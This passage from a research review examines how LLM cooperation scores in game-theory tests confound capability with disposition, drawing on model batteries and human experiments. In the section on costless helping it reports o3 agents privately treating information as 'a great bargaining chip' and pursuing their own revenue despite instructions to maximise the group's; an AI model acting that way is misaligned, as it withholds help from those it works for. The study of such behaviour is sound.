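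Reasoning models are not always more capable than non-reasoning models. Four of the five reasoning versions in *Corrupted by Reasoning* are settings of the small models o1-mini and o3-mini. A non-reasoning model can have broader knowledge than a small reasoning model, so the gap in cooperation between the two groups doesn't show how cooperation changes with general capability.

Comparing two models can't give a capability loading without measuring the capability gap between them, even when the reasoning model is clearly stronger. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, o1 cooperated 79 percentage points less than GPT-4o. If o1 is one standard deviation more capable, the loading is −0.79, and if it is two, the loading is about −0.40. Either figure may also reflect differences in the models' dispositions.

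Comparisons within a single model avoid some of these problems and give less dramatic results. When Li and Shirado turned on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking, its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 percentage points in the two dilemmas. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its contributions from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens but reduced its earnings from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round. Its agents relied more on punishment at higher effort, and each punishment destroyed 1 of the punisher's tokens and 3 of the target's. The high-effort version would therefore rank first on a score based on contributions and last on one based on earnings.

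De Melo and colleagues recommend testing one model at several levels of reasoning. Researchers could test the model at each level in both one-shot and repeated games, with the same goal in every prompt. This would measure the effect of thinking longer, but not that of the knowledge and skill a more capable model gains from its training.

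## Large test batteries that average over many games

Two recent studies test dozens of models at once rather than pairs. Both reduce many games to a few numbers, so their conclusions may depend on which games they include.

Affonso had 25 models play 38 games. Ten of the games make up the cooperation score. The rest test coordination, trust, fairness, competition, bargaining, risk and *strategic depth*, the ability to think several steps ahead. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares this with a human rate of about 37%, but that figure comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, while the models knew they would play ten rounds.

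The models differed much less in the other games. Coordination scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 and strategic depth scores from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso concludes that the models have much the same strategic competence and differ mainly in disposition. If so, competence could hardly confound the cooperation score, because it would barely vary between models.

But the evidence for equal competence is weak. One of the six coordination games is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Good players match only half the time, so better strategy doesn't raise the score as it can in the other games, and the average may hide differences in skill. Strategic depth also varied noticeably, and was higher for the thinking model in all three pairs in which Affonso compared a thinking model with its ordinary counterpart.

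### What models do in the last round

The last round of a game with a known end is the closest thing to a one-shot game in this battery. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated before and during that round. The last column gives a hypothetical score in which round ten counts for half the total instead of a tenth.

| Model | Rounds 1–9 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Score if round 10 counts for half |
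|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.1% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.5% | 54.1% | 0.0% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.7% | 30.4% | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

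Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and always defected in round ten, which is the best a selfish player can do against tit-for-tat. Its 54% cooperation rate in round nine is an average over all its opponents, including programs that always defect. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start, as backward induction implies a selfish player should, and so lost the gains from cooperating with partners who reciprocate. Since both models look selfish in round ten, Gemini 3 Pro's much higher score may reflect better strategy rather than more goodwill.

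Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated as often in the tenth and final round as in the ninth. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round of such games. Affonso suggests that the newest Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that they cite fairness and mutual benefit as reasons even at the end. But he acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction to these choices. Guo's GPT-4 players also kept cooperating in the last round, partly by mistake.

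Some of these differences don't show in the overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% and 70.9%, but Sonnet 4.6 cooperated almost twice as often in round ten. If both models were selfish and Sonnet 4.6 were the better strategist, it should have cooperated less in that round.

Between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, cooperation rose by 53 percentage points in the first nine rounds but fell from 1% to 0% in round ten. Giving the last round more weight would shrink the upward trend but could hardly reverse it, because the older model's last-round cooperation was already near zero.

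### Does the developer matter more than capability?

The best evidence for Affonso's claim that a model's developer is the main predictor of its cooperation comes from the nine frontier models, which all played against the same kind of opponents. Anthropic's four models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, OpenAI's three between 23.0% and 53.7%, and Google's two 35.7% and 56.2%. The developer accounts for 69% of the variance in this group, compared with about 25% expected by chance for nine models from three developers.

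The case is weaker across all 25 models. The table Affonso cites for the claim lists average scores by developer but doesn't compare how much variance each factor explains. In the published scores, developer accounts for about 40% of the variance, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Splitting the models into nine frontier models and 16 cheaper ones accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% expected by chance. So a model's tier predicts its score about as well as its developer does, even though there are only two tiers and seven developers.

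Cooperation also rises with model tier within some companies. Anthropic's larger models cooperate more than its Haiku models. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, the cooperation rate was 15.1% for the nano version, 38.5% for the mini version and 53.7% for the full model. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% and the larger GPT-5.4 48.4%. Google's models are an exception, as Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

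Affonso takes the rise as a sign that larger models can better represent the cooperative norms in their training data. However, the frontier models played only against fixed programs, while the cheaper models also played against themselves and each other. Many of the cheaper models rarely cooperate, so the opponents that cheaper models faced cooperated less. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50%.

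Both models mostly reciprocate, so their cooperation rates depend heavily on their opponents. After a round in which the opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time and Haiku 68.5%. After a defection, the rates were 4.5% and 5.1%. Over rounds two to ten, Opus averaged 68% and Haiku 37%. If Haiku had responded the same way but its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have averaged about 51%, and the gap would have been 17 percentage points instead of 32. This adjustment probably corrects too much, because programs like tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player who cooperates more, so Opus's opponents cooperated more partly because Opus did.

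Comparing OpenAI's nano and mini models partly avoids this problem, because all of these models were in the cheaper group. The larger model cooperated more in both generations, by 23 and 5 percentage points.

The frontier scores are also less precise. Each frontier model played each opponent once per game, and its cooperation score is based on 56 to 90 matches, compared with 262 to 616 for the cheaper models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 46%.

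Some of the published trial counts are inconsistent. The methods section gives 54,560 trials for the cheaper models and about 3,300 for the frontier models, but the stated total is 51,906. The per-model counts do sum to 51,906, with 47,969 for the cheaper group and 3,937 for the frontier group. The notes on the final-round analysis give only 7 to 20 matches per model, but the results table has at least 56 for each.

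The cheaper models' totals fall in fairly even steps from one developer to the next, from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. The totals would be similar if every cheaper model had played all the others equally often. We would expect this pattern if the software recorded each match between two models under only one of them. If so, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score includes matches against all the other cheaper models, and Qwen's includes almost none of them. Affonso has published the data, so other researchers can check this.

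### What other games would do to this score

Affonso's battery contains no one-shot games. Results from other studies suggest that adding some could change the ranking, though it is hard to say how. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.0% on the battery, but it cooperated close to 0% of the time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, who told it to maximise its own points. If such games made up half of the battery, its score would fall to about 35%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated at least 93% of the time in the one-shot dilemmas of Li and Shirado, who gave it no goal. With their prompt, Anthropic's lead might grow. The effect of adding one-shot games would therefore depend as much on the wording of the instructions as on the number of games added.

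One game in the battery gives a lower cooperation score to pairs that cooperate more competently. In Affonso's "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 7 points and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, so in a pair that wanted the highest possible total, each player would defect half the time. The pair's cooperation rate would be 50%, while a pair that cooperated in every round would score 100% and earn less.

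### One slope for six games

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 models that anyone can download. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest has 70 billion. In the standard set-up, two groups of five players play five rounds, and the prompt shows the current round and the total. There are six games:

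- **Weakest link:** each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort.
- **Common pool:** each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The game triples what is left and shares it equally.
- **Common pool with sanctions:** players can also pay to punish members of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** the players have ten rounds to contribute 100 tokens between them. If they fail, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses their savings.
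- **O-Ring:** players pay to improve the quality of their own work, and the game multiplies the qualities together, so one careless player can ruin the team's output.
- **Public goods:** players divide tokens between themselves, their group and everyone.

Kumar and colleagues score each model by its distance from the *Pareto optimum*, an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A score of 0 means the model plays at the optimum and 1 means it plays the selfish equilibrium, so lower scores are more cooperative.

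Their regression combines all six games. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the distance by 0.058 (the running text gives 0.051), with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.099. Thinking versions of models were no more or less cooperative on average, and neither were models with higher scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. However, the interval for thinking runs from −0.067 to +0.110, which includes effects in both directions larger than that of a tenfold increase in parameters.

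The choice of game matters much more than model size. Models were 0.523 closer to the optimum in the weakest-link game than in the collective-risk game, a difference nine times the effect of a tenfold increase in parameters. About 64% of play in the weakest-link game was close to the optimum, compared with 0.5% in the common-pool game.

The regression gives each game its own average level but assumes that size has the same effect in all of them. It has the form

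distance = (level of the game) + β × log₁₀(size) + (other terms),

with a single β for all six games. Suppose that the true slope is −0.15 in four games and +0.126 in the other two. The average is −0.058, exactly what the researchers would find if larger models were slightly more cooperative in every game. Separate levels for each game don't help, because they only record that some games are easier than others. To find opposite signs, the regression would need an interaction between size and game, so that each game could have its own slope.

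Kumar and colleagues don't report separate slopes, but their appendix describes how some small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 1B) and some larger ones (OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4) played.

| Game and choice | Small models | Larger models | Who made the more generous choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, tokens taken (0–10) | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 | Larger models |
| Weakest link, effort (0–10) | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 | Small models |
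| Collective risk, tokens given per round (0–10) | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 | Small models |

Model size therefore seems to have opposite effects in the two games. Even when scored by distance from the optimum, the larger models did better in the common-pool game and worse in the weakest-link game, where the best outcome requires everyone to choose 10. If a battery contained only these two games, the sign-change formula, using the midpoints of these ranges, would put the reversal at about 70% of the weight on the weakest-link game. This figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a few models that Kumar and colleagues chose as examples.

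A score based on generosity would be even more sensitive to the mix. Such a score could express each midpoint as a percentage of the most generous possible choice, so that taking nothing from the common pool counts as 100%. The average over the three games is then 65% for the small models and 49% for the larger ones. Without the collective-risk game, it is 51% for the small models and 66% for the larger ones, so dropping one game changes which group scores higher.

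Generosity isn't obviously the better measure, though. In the collective-risk game, each player needs to give only 1 token per round to reach the target in ten rounds, so a small model that gives 9 wastes most of its money. Kumar and colleagues think that the small models fail to tell the games apart and fall back on extreme choices. If they are right, some of the apparent gain in cooperation with size comes from understanding the rules better.

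### Is cooperation more than ability?

Kumar and colleagues claim that a model's cooperative disposition is a distinct property that general ability can't explain. Their main evidence is a second experiment, in which teams of agents running the same models shared a budget while analysing a dataset and writing a scientific report. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The results cover 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other conditions.

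The researchers tested whether cooperation in the games was just a by-product of ability by checking whether a model's play helped to predict how good its reports were, even among equally able models. They controlled for three benchmarks (of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions), for size and for whether the model was a thinking version. All six games still helped to predict accuracy and quality, and five helped to predict completeness. Most of these results held when the researchers estimated the game scores without any information from the reports. This is better evidence than a simple correlation between capability and cooperation, because it suggests that the games measure something useful that standard benchmarks miss.

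But the missing factor may be strategic competence rather than disposition. None of the three benchmarks tests it, so a model that is unusually good at reasoning about partners for its general ability could do well in the games and also manage a shared budget well. Kumar and colleagues warn that some hidden capability could drive both results, and they describe their findings as predictive rather than causal.

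A single disposition also doesn't easily explain the directions of the effects. Models that took more from the common pool wrote better reports, while models that took more in the version with sanctions wrote worse ones. The researchers suggest that responding to the threat of punishment matters more than the amount taken. Alternatively, the two measures may be too similar for the regression to separate reliably, which often produces large effects with opposite signs.

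The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Each model has only one set of game scores, so the analysis has 41 independent profiles, no matter how many reports the teams write. The published equation has no term for the remaining differences between models, so it treats repeated reports from one model almost as if they came from different models.

The finding that mathematical ability doesn't affect cooperation in the games has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues ran MATH-500 themselves for 25 of the 41 models, and some scores look odd. Qwen3.5-9B scored 51.2, below the smaller Qwen3.5-4B (62.2) and far below the older Qwen3-8B (87.4). Errors in measuring ability usually make its effect look smaller than it is.

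### When helping costs nothing

In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, agents could help each other without giving anything up, because they kept a copy of whatever they sent. OpenAI's o3 still completed only a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. Strategic calculation doesn't explain this gap, since neither a selfish agent nor one that followed its instructions to maximise the group's revenue had a direct reason to withhold anything.

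o3 seems to have treated the task as a negotiation anyway. Yadav and colleagues searched the private notes that agents wrote each round for talk of withholding information or using it as leverage. They found it in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". This could be profitable if the other agents would share only in exchange for something. But all ten agents were copies of o3, so they probably all waited for each other.

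Paying agents to share helped o3 more than any other model. When each piece of information earned the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task, the number of tasks o3 completed rose from 34 to 100. This suggests that o3 was taking its own revenue into account, despite its instructions. It still reached only 49% of the maximum, although with the bonus even a selfish agent should have answered every request.

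o3-mini's private notes don't explain its behaviour. Only 0.1% of them mentioned withholding or leverage, yet it did almost as badly as o3 when it only had to answer requests. The table shows all eight models' results as a percentage of the maximum. In the last two columns, a program either made all the requests or answered them all.

| Model | Full task | Model only answers requests | Model only makes requests and submits |
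|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 and o3-mini are 33 percentage points apart on the full task but within 3 points of each other on each half of it. A composite that averaged the two halves would put both at about 55%. The gap must therefore come from how requesting and answering interact, or from differences between runs. The appendix gives some reason to suspect the latter. In the table on private notes, o3-mini completed an average of 27 tasks per run, fewer than o3's 34, whereas in the main experiment it completed 103.

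The models' ranking also depends on which half of the task is scored. Of the eight models, o3 ranks last at answering requests and second at making them. Only answering requests tests willingness to help, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does well at it despite a poor overall result.

The weak correlation between capability and performance on the full task was calculated using Chatbot Arena ratings for capability, which come from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. If the correlation is also weak across more than eight models, adding similar tasks to a battery would pull the battery's capability loading towards zero, whether the other games had made it positive or negative.

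## Human experiments on intelligence and cooperation

In studies of language models, differences in competence are hard to separate from differences in training. Researchers who study people can measure reasoning ability with a test unrelated to cooperation, then observe how the same people play the games. Some also measure generosity separately.

### Sorting players by intelligence

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested 792 people, most of them students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, participants first solved 30 puzzles from Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves picking the missing piece of a pattern. On a later day, the researchers put those who scored above the median in one session and the rest in another, without telling them why. The two groups had similar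 personality scores. Everyone played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 50, 48, 25 and 12, changing partners after each repeated game.

In one version, with 130 people, the chance of another round was 75%. High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at about the same rate in the first few games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups. In the other version, with 110 people, the chance of another round was 50%, and cooperation was low in both groups. The result for the high-scoring groups leaves out one of their four sessions, in which cooperation rose over time. Proto and colleagues treat that session as an anomaly, but it is a quarter of their evidence on high-scoring players in this version.

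A good strategist need not defect in the 50% version, because with these payoffs mutual cooperation is an equilibrium above a continuation probability of 0.08 and risk dominant above about 0.39. But cooperating takes more trust in partners than it does in the 75% version. When the chance of another round is 75%, conditional cooperation (a strategy such as tit-for-tat or grim trigger) beats permanent defection if at least 16% of partners also cooperate conditionally. When the chance is 50%, at least 38% must do so. The table shows the strategies that Proto and colleagues estimated from the last five games.

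| Strategy | High scorers, 75% chance | Low scorers, 75% chance | High scorers, 50% chance | Low scorers, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 4% | 44% | 60% | 77% |
| Cooperate conditionally | 87% | 53% | 40% | 23% |
| Always cooperate | 9% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

In the longer games, low scorers who always defected earned about 29 points per round, when conditional cooperation would have earned them 36. In the shorter games, the two strategies earned almost exactly the same in the high scorers' groups, and defection earned more in the low scorers' groups. High scorers may therefore have cooperated little because their partners cooperated little, rather than because the game required it. Since neither continuation probability was below 0.08, the experiment can't show whether intelligence lowers cooperation where defection is clearly best.

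The results count against the idea that intelligent people are simply nicer. If they were, they should have cooperated more in the first games and in the shorter ones, but they did not. In a questionnaire, the two groups were also about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good.

The difference seems to come from small lapses that add up. After a round of mutual cooperation, players defected only about 2.5% of the time, but those with low intelligence scores did so more often. Intelligence had no clear effect on such lapses in two coordination games where breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain. Intelligence mattered when a player had to give up a small gain now to avoid a larger loss later.

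Cooperation also depended on who else was in the session. Another 110 people played in sessions that mixed high and low scorers. In these, high scorers cooperated more than low scorers, but cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged. Over the first twelve games, cooperation was about 14 percentage points lower in low-scoring sessions than in mixed ones, but did not differ significantly between high-scoring and mixed sessions.

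Proto and colleagues also sorted 114 people by agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust and so is closer than intelligence to a cooperative disposition. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, but most of the gap disappeared with practice. A score based on opening moves in the first games would therefore have reflected agreeableness, while one based on later games would mainly have reflected intelligence.

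### Two kinds of mistake

A player can fail to cooperate by losing track of a strategy or by failing to carry it out. *Rationality and Cooperation* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos, 2026) tried to separate these mistakes in an experiment with 256 people, sorting them by how consistent their choices were rather than by intelligence. Each person made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. The price of points in each account changed every time. The consistency score measures how closely a person's choices match those of someone with stable preferences who never wastes money.

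Players then played 30 repeated games, only with people in the same quarter of the ranking. The games used the same payoffs as Proto and colleagues and had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Consistency did not predict whether someone cooperated in the very first round. By the last games, the top quarter cooperated nearly 80% of the time and the other three quarters about 50%.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues describe each strategy as a set of states. A tit-for-tat player, for example, is either cooperating or retaliating. In an *action error*, the player knows the current state but makes the wrong move. In a *transition error*, the player moves to the wrong state, perhaps by failing to register that the partner defected. The researchers looked for the strategy and error rates that best explained each person's choices.

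| Estimated error rate | Top quarter, first half | Top quarter, second half | Others, first half | Others, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action errors | 8.5% | 2.4% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| Transition errors | 2.6% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

Differences in error rate add up over a repeated game. A game with a 75% chance of another round lasts four rounds on average, so the two players make eight choices between them. If both intend to cooperate throughout, the chance that neither makes an action error in those eight choices is about 82% at an error rate of 2.4% and about 49% at 8.5%.

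Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues conclude that consistency reduces action errors while intelligence reduces transition errors. The claim about intelligence relies on an earlier study that sorted people by intelligence. The two effects are also less distinct than they suggest, because in the second half of the experiment the most consistent quarter of participants made only about half as many transition errors as the others, a statistically significant difference. The method allows for only four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger), so someone who deliberately forgave a partner's first defection would appear to have made an error.

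### The same people in one-shot and repeated games

A Spanish experiment comes closest to testing whether the effect of ability changes sign. The researchers gave 162 students a 40-question test of abstract reasoning and a dictator game with €10 to share, then divided them into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each. Students played only within their own group, first in ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and then in three ten-round games, each with a fixed partner.

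Better reasoners cooperated less in the one-shot games but more in the first ten-round game. More generous students cooperated more in the one-shot games, but generosity made no difference in the first ten-round game. The strong reasoners answered about ten more questions correctly than the weak ones. According to the estimates, among players with the same expectations about their partners, a gap of that size cut the odds of cooperating by roughly 60% in the one-shot games and raised them by roughly 80% in the first ten-round game.

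The one-shot games also show how the confound can hide a difference in disposition. Students who were both generous and good at reasoning cooperated about as often as students who were neither. The two groups would have received about the same one-shot cooperation score, even though the generous students gave away about €3 more in the dictator game.

The evidence that ability raises cooperation in repeated games is weaker. The effect was statistically significant only in the first of the three ten-round games, and comparing the four groups instead of individual scores showed no significant difference even in that game. By the third game the effect was zero. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, by contrast, the gap grew with practice. The Spanish students played only three repeated games and knew when each would end, which may explain the difference. They also always played the one-shot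 games first, so the better reasoners may have adapted faster to the change of rules.

Even generous students rarely cooperated when they expected their partner to defect. Cooperating despite that expectation made up less than 3% of decisions in the one-shot games. Generous students with weaker reasoning were also the most optimistic about their partners, often wrongly. One-shot cooperation in this experiment therefore partly reflected mistaken optimism.

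### Conflicting evidence on one-shot games

In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that their result arises because the human brain evolved in conditions unlike an anonymous laboratory game, and more intelligent people are better at understanding the unfamiliar situation. This resembles the argument that weaker players fall back on a habit from everyday life.

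*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) describes a contrary result from an experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) with trainee truck drivers. Each of two players received $5. The first decided whether to send all of it to the second, who then decided how much to send back, and the experimenter doubled whatever either of them sent. Trainees with higher intelligence scores were more likely to send the money.

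Sending the $5 could still be selfish, because the second player sees the first player's move and sending is profitable if the second player returns more than $2.50. In an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players choose at the same time, so cooperation can't earn such a reward. A person who correctly expects others to be fair might therefore send the money in the sequential game but defect in the simultaneous one.

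But selfishness doesn't explain why second players with higher scores returned more when they had received money and less when they had not. A selfish player would keep the money, since returning it to a stranger after the last move brings nothing back. The more able trainees may have had a stronger sense of fairness or applied a rule of reciprocity more consistently. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review two similar experiments. One found no statistically significant link between intelligence and sending money first, and the other found none between intelligence and how trusting people said they were.

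On this evidence, intelligence may lower cooperation when players move at the same time and raise it when one player moves first. If so, a composite score that groups both kinds of game as one-shot would average opposite effects.

### Individuals and pairs

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues had 83 pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma that the students knew would last ten rounds. The students took an intelligence test after the game, so the test couldn't influence how they played. An individual's score did not significantly predict how often that person cooperated, but a pair's average score predicted how often both players cooperated in the same round. Both players cooperated in 22% of rounds overall, and the estimated rate is about 32% for pairs in which both players score one standard deviation above the mean.

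Able players may be better at matching each other's choices, which could reconcile these seemingly contradictory findings. If two people each cooperate 40% of the time, they could both cooperate in anywhere from 0% to 40% of rounds. When both players had cooperated in the first round, those with higher scores were more likely to cooperate again in the second, although this result rests on only 51 observations. An effect could therefore appear in a count of joint cooperation but not in a cooperation rate, which counts each player's choices separately.

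These studies all compare people who may differ in many ways besides intelligence. Another approach is to temporarily reduce some players' ability. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Smith (2012), who asked players in a four-person repeated prisoner's dilemma to remember either two digits or seven. There was limited evidence that players with two digits to remember cooperated more in the early rounds and moved faster towards joint defection in the last five. This fits the prediction that, in a game with a known end, competence raises cooperation early and lowers it late. Differences in disposition are a less likely explanation because the memory task created the difference between the groups.

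### A general cooperative trait in people

Personality psychologists had 276 people play the dictator game and a trust game, then used a statistical model to separate what all the decisions shared from what was specific to one game. The shared part, a general factor, was moderately associated with how altruistic, trusting and trustworthy people rated themselves, and with how people who knew them rated them. So the factor seems to reflect more than the similar design of the two games.

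When 200 of the participants returned and played again, the general factor no longer significantly predicted either kind of rating. The researchers suggest that experience with the games changes which traits the games measure. The smaller sample also makes an association harder to detect, so the link may have persisted.

Neither game had repeated rounds with the same partner, so the study doesn't show whether the trait would extend to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where opposite effects of ability could hide it.

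### What carries over to language models

The human studies support the idea that the effect of competence depends on the game, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to language models. Proto and colleagues compared groups with similar personalities, so they could attribute the gap in cooperation mainly to intelligence, whereas the same training process shapes both a language model's ability and its behaviour towards others. In the Spanish experiment, generosity and reasoning were only weakly negatively correlated (−0.17), but in Li and Shirado's experiments, all four reasoning models gave away less in the dictator game than their non-reasoning counterparts. Disposition and ability may therefore be harder to separate in models than in people.

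Human players in these experiments also get more practice than language models usually do. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues and by Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues, ability or consistency made little difference to people's first choices, and the gaps developed over many games with new partners. In the Spanish experiment, however, ability mattered in the first repeated game, then its effect faded. A language model usually starts each match with no memory of earlier ones, so a typical test is more like a person's first game than their thirtieth. But a model's training data may include a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma, while most of the Warwick students had never studied game theory.

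The effect of partners' ability is more likely to carry over to AI models. A model that plays against copies of itself is like a student in a sorted session, where everyone has about the same ability. Strong models may then look much more cooperative than weak ones, because their partners are also stronger. With a mixed set of opponents, the gap could be smaller, as it was between high and low scorers in the mixed sessions.

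Researchers could also look for lapses in models by counting how often a model defects after both players have cooperated. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 defected after an opponent's cooperation much more often than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 did. Some of Haiku's defections may be failures to follow a strategy, as such defections seem to be in people. Others may be deliberate attempts to exploit the opponent, and researchers can't distinguish the two from the count alone.

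## Ways to build a score that separates competence from disposition

To find out how willing a model is to cooperate, a researcher has to remove the effect of the model's competence from its score or hold that effect constant. There are at least five ways to try this, and each depends on assumptions that can fail.

### Reporting the types of game separately

The simplest approach is to report separate cooperation rates for one-shot games, repeated games with an uncertain end, and known final rounds. Competence should push these rates in different directions, so the three rates together are more informative than their average.

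| One-shot | Uncertain end | Known final round | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | A selfish model that plans ahead |
| High | High | High | A cooperative disposition, or a habit of cooperating whatever the rules |
| About 50% | About 50% | About 50% | Random choices |
| Low | Low | Low | A selfish model that ignores later rounds or distrusts its partners |

The second row matters most to a developer looking for a cooperative model, but the three rates can't distinguish a disposition from a habit of contributing. A public goods game with a multiplier below 1 might, because contributing would make the group poorer. A model that cared about the others should keep its money, while a habitual contributor would still give.

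Separate scores also help only if people keep them separate. *Safetywashing* describes how researchers who tested models on corrupted inputs proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. The paper therefore recommends benchmarks that control for capability by design instead of relying on researchers to use the scores carefully.

### Sorting the games and recording the answers

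A researcher also has to know which type each game is. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected their earlier paper after getting this wrong. Seven models had played 1,855 games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange messages before each round. The first version said that this game lasted between 7 and 15 rounds and that the players knew the upper limit, and it compared the models with the theoretical prediction for a known end, which is to defect throughout. That prediction did not apply, because every game lasted 15 rounds and the prompt gave only the current round number.

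This kind of error could look like a capability effect. The models cooperated in about 90% of their actual answers in rounds 11 to 15. If a researcher believes the models know the end is near, this looks like goodwill or a failure of backward induction. But a competent selfish player might also cooperate if it doesn't know when the game ends, so models that got better at sustaining cooperation could appear to become kinder. The error could also unbalance a composite score. In the six-game example, a researcher who mistook one repeated game for a one-shot game would think the test had three of each, when it really had two one-shot and four repeated games. The score's correlation with capability would then be 0.28 instead of zero.

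Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found a recording error. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program recorded these empty answers as defections. This happened in 78% of the decisions by Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. A model that always tried to cooperate but returned nothing that often would get a cooperation rate of 22%. Models that reason at greater length are more likely to run out of tokens, so cooperation could seem to fall as reasoning improves.

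The empty answers also made cooperation seem to decline more sharply over the rounds, a pattern expected of competent players who know when the game will end. The recorded rate fell from 90% in the first two rounds to 76% in rounds nine and ten. Without the empty answers, it fell only from 95% to 89%.

In an auction game, by contrast, the program made Kimi K2 look more competent than it was by replacing its unusable answers with the theoretically optimal bid. This affected 89% of Kimi K2's bids.

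The first version reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at a bluffing game and skill at predicting a partner's confidence. Only four models had enough valid answers in both games to check this. Their correlation was −0.36 (95% interval −0.96 to +0.85), and Pechon-Elkins and Chun concluded that their data were inconclusive.

### Balancing the games

If one-shot and repeated games have opposite capability loadings, a researcher can choose weights that make them cancel. The loadings have to be estimated on models other than the ones being scored. Otherwise the weights would remove any correlation between capability and the score in those models, including a real link between capability and disposition.

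The loadings will also be uncertain. The earlier loadings of −0.25 and +0.15 balance at a one-shot share of 37.5%, but if the true loadings could be anywhere from −0.35 to −0.15 and from +0.10 to +0.20, the share that balances them could be between 22% and 57%. A test with a 37.5% share could then have a loading between −0.07 and +0.07, which is small but might still reorder models with similar scores.

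The loadings might also change as new models appear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a negative correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks, but the correlation was +0.07 among the 19 models added later. Although the samples are too small to prove a real change, a correction based on the original models would have been too strong for the new ones.

One-shot games may also stop offsetting the positive capability loading of repeated games. If nearly every model defects in one-shot games, as the newer models did in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, the capability loading of those games is close to zero. Researchers could raise one-shot cooperation rates by reducing the payoff that players give up by cooperating, but they would then have to estimate the loadings again.

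### Correcting the score for capability

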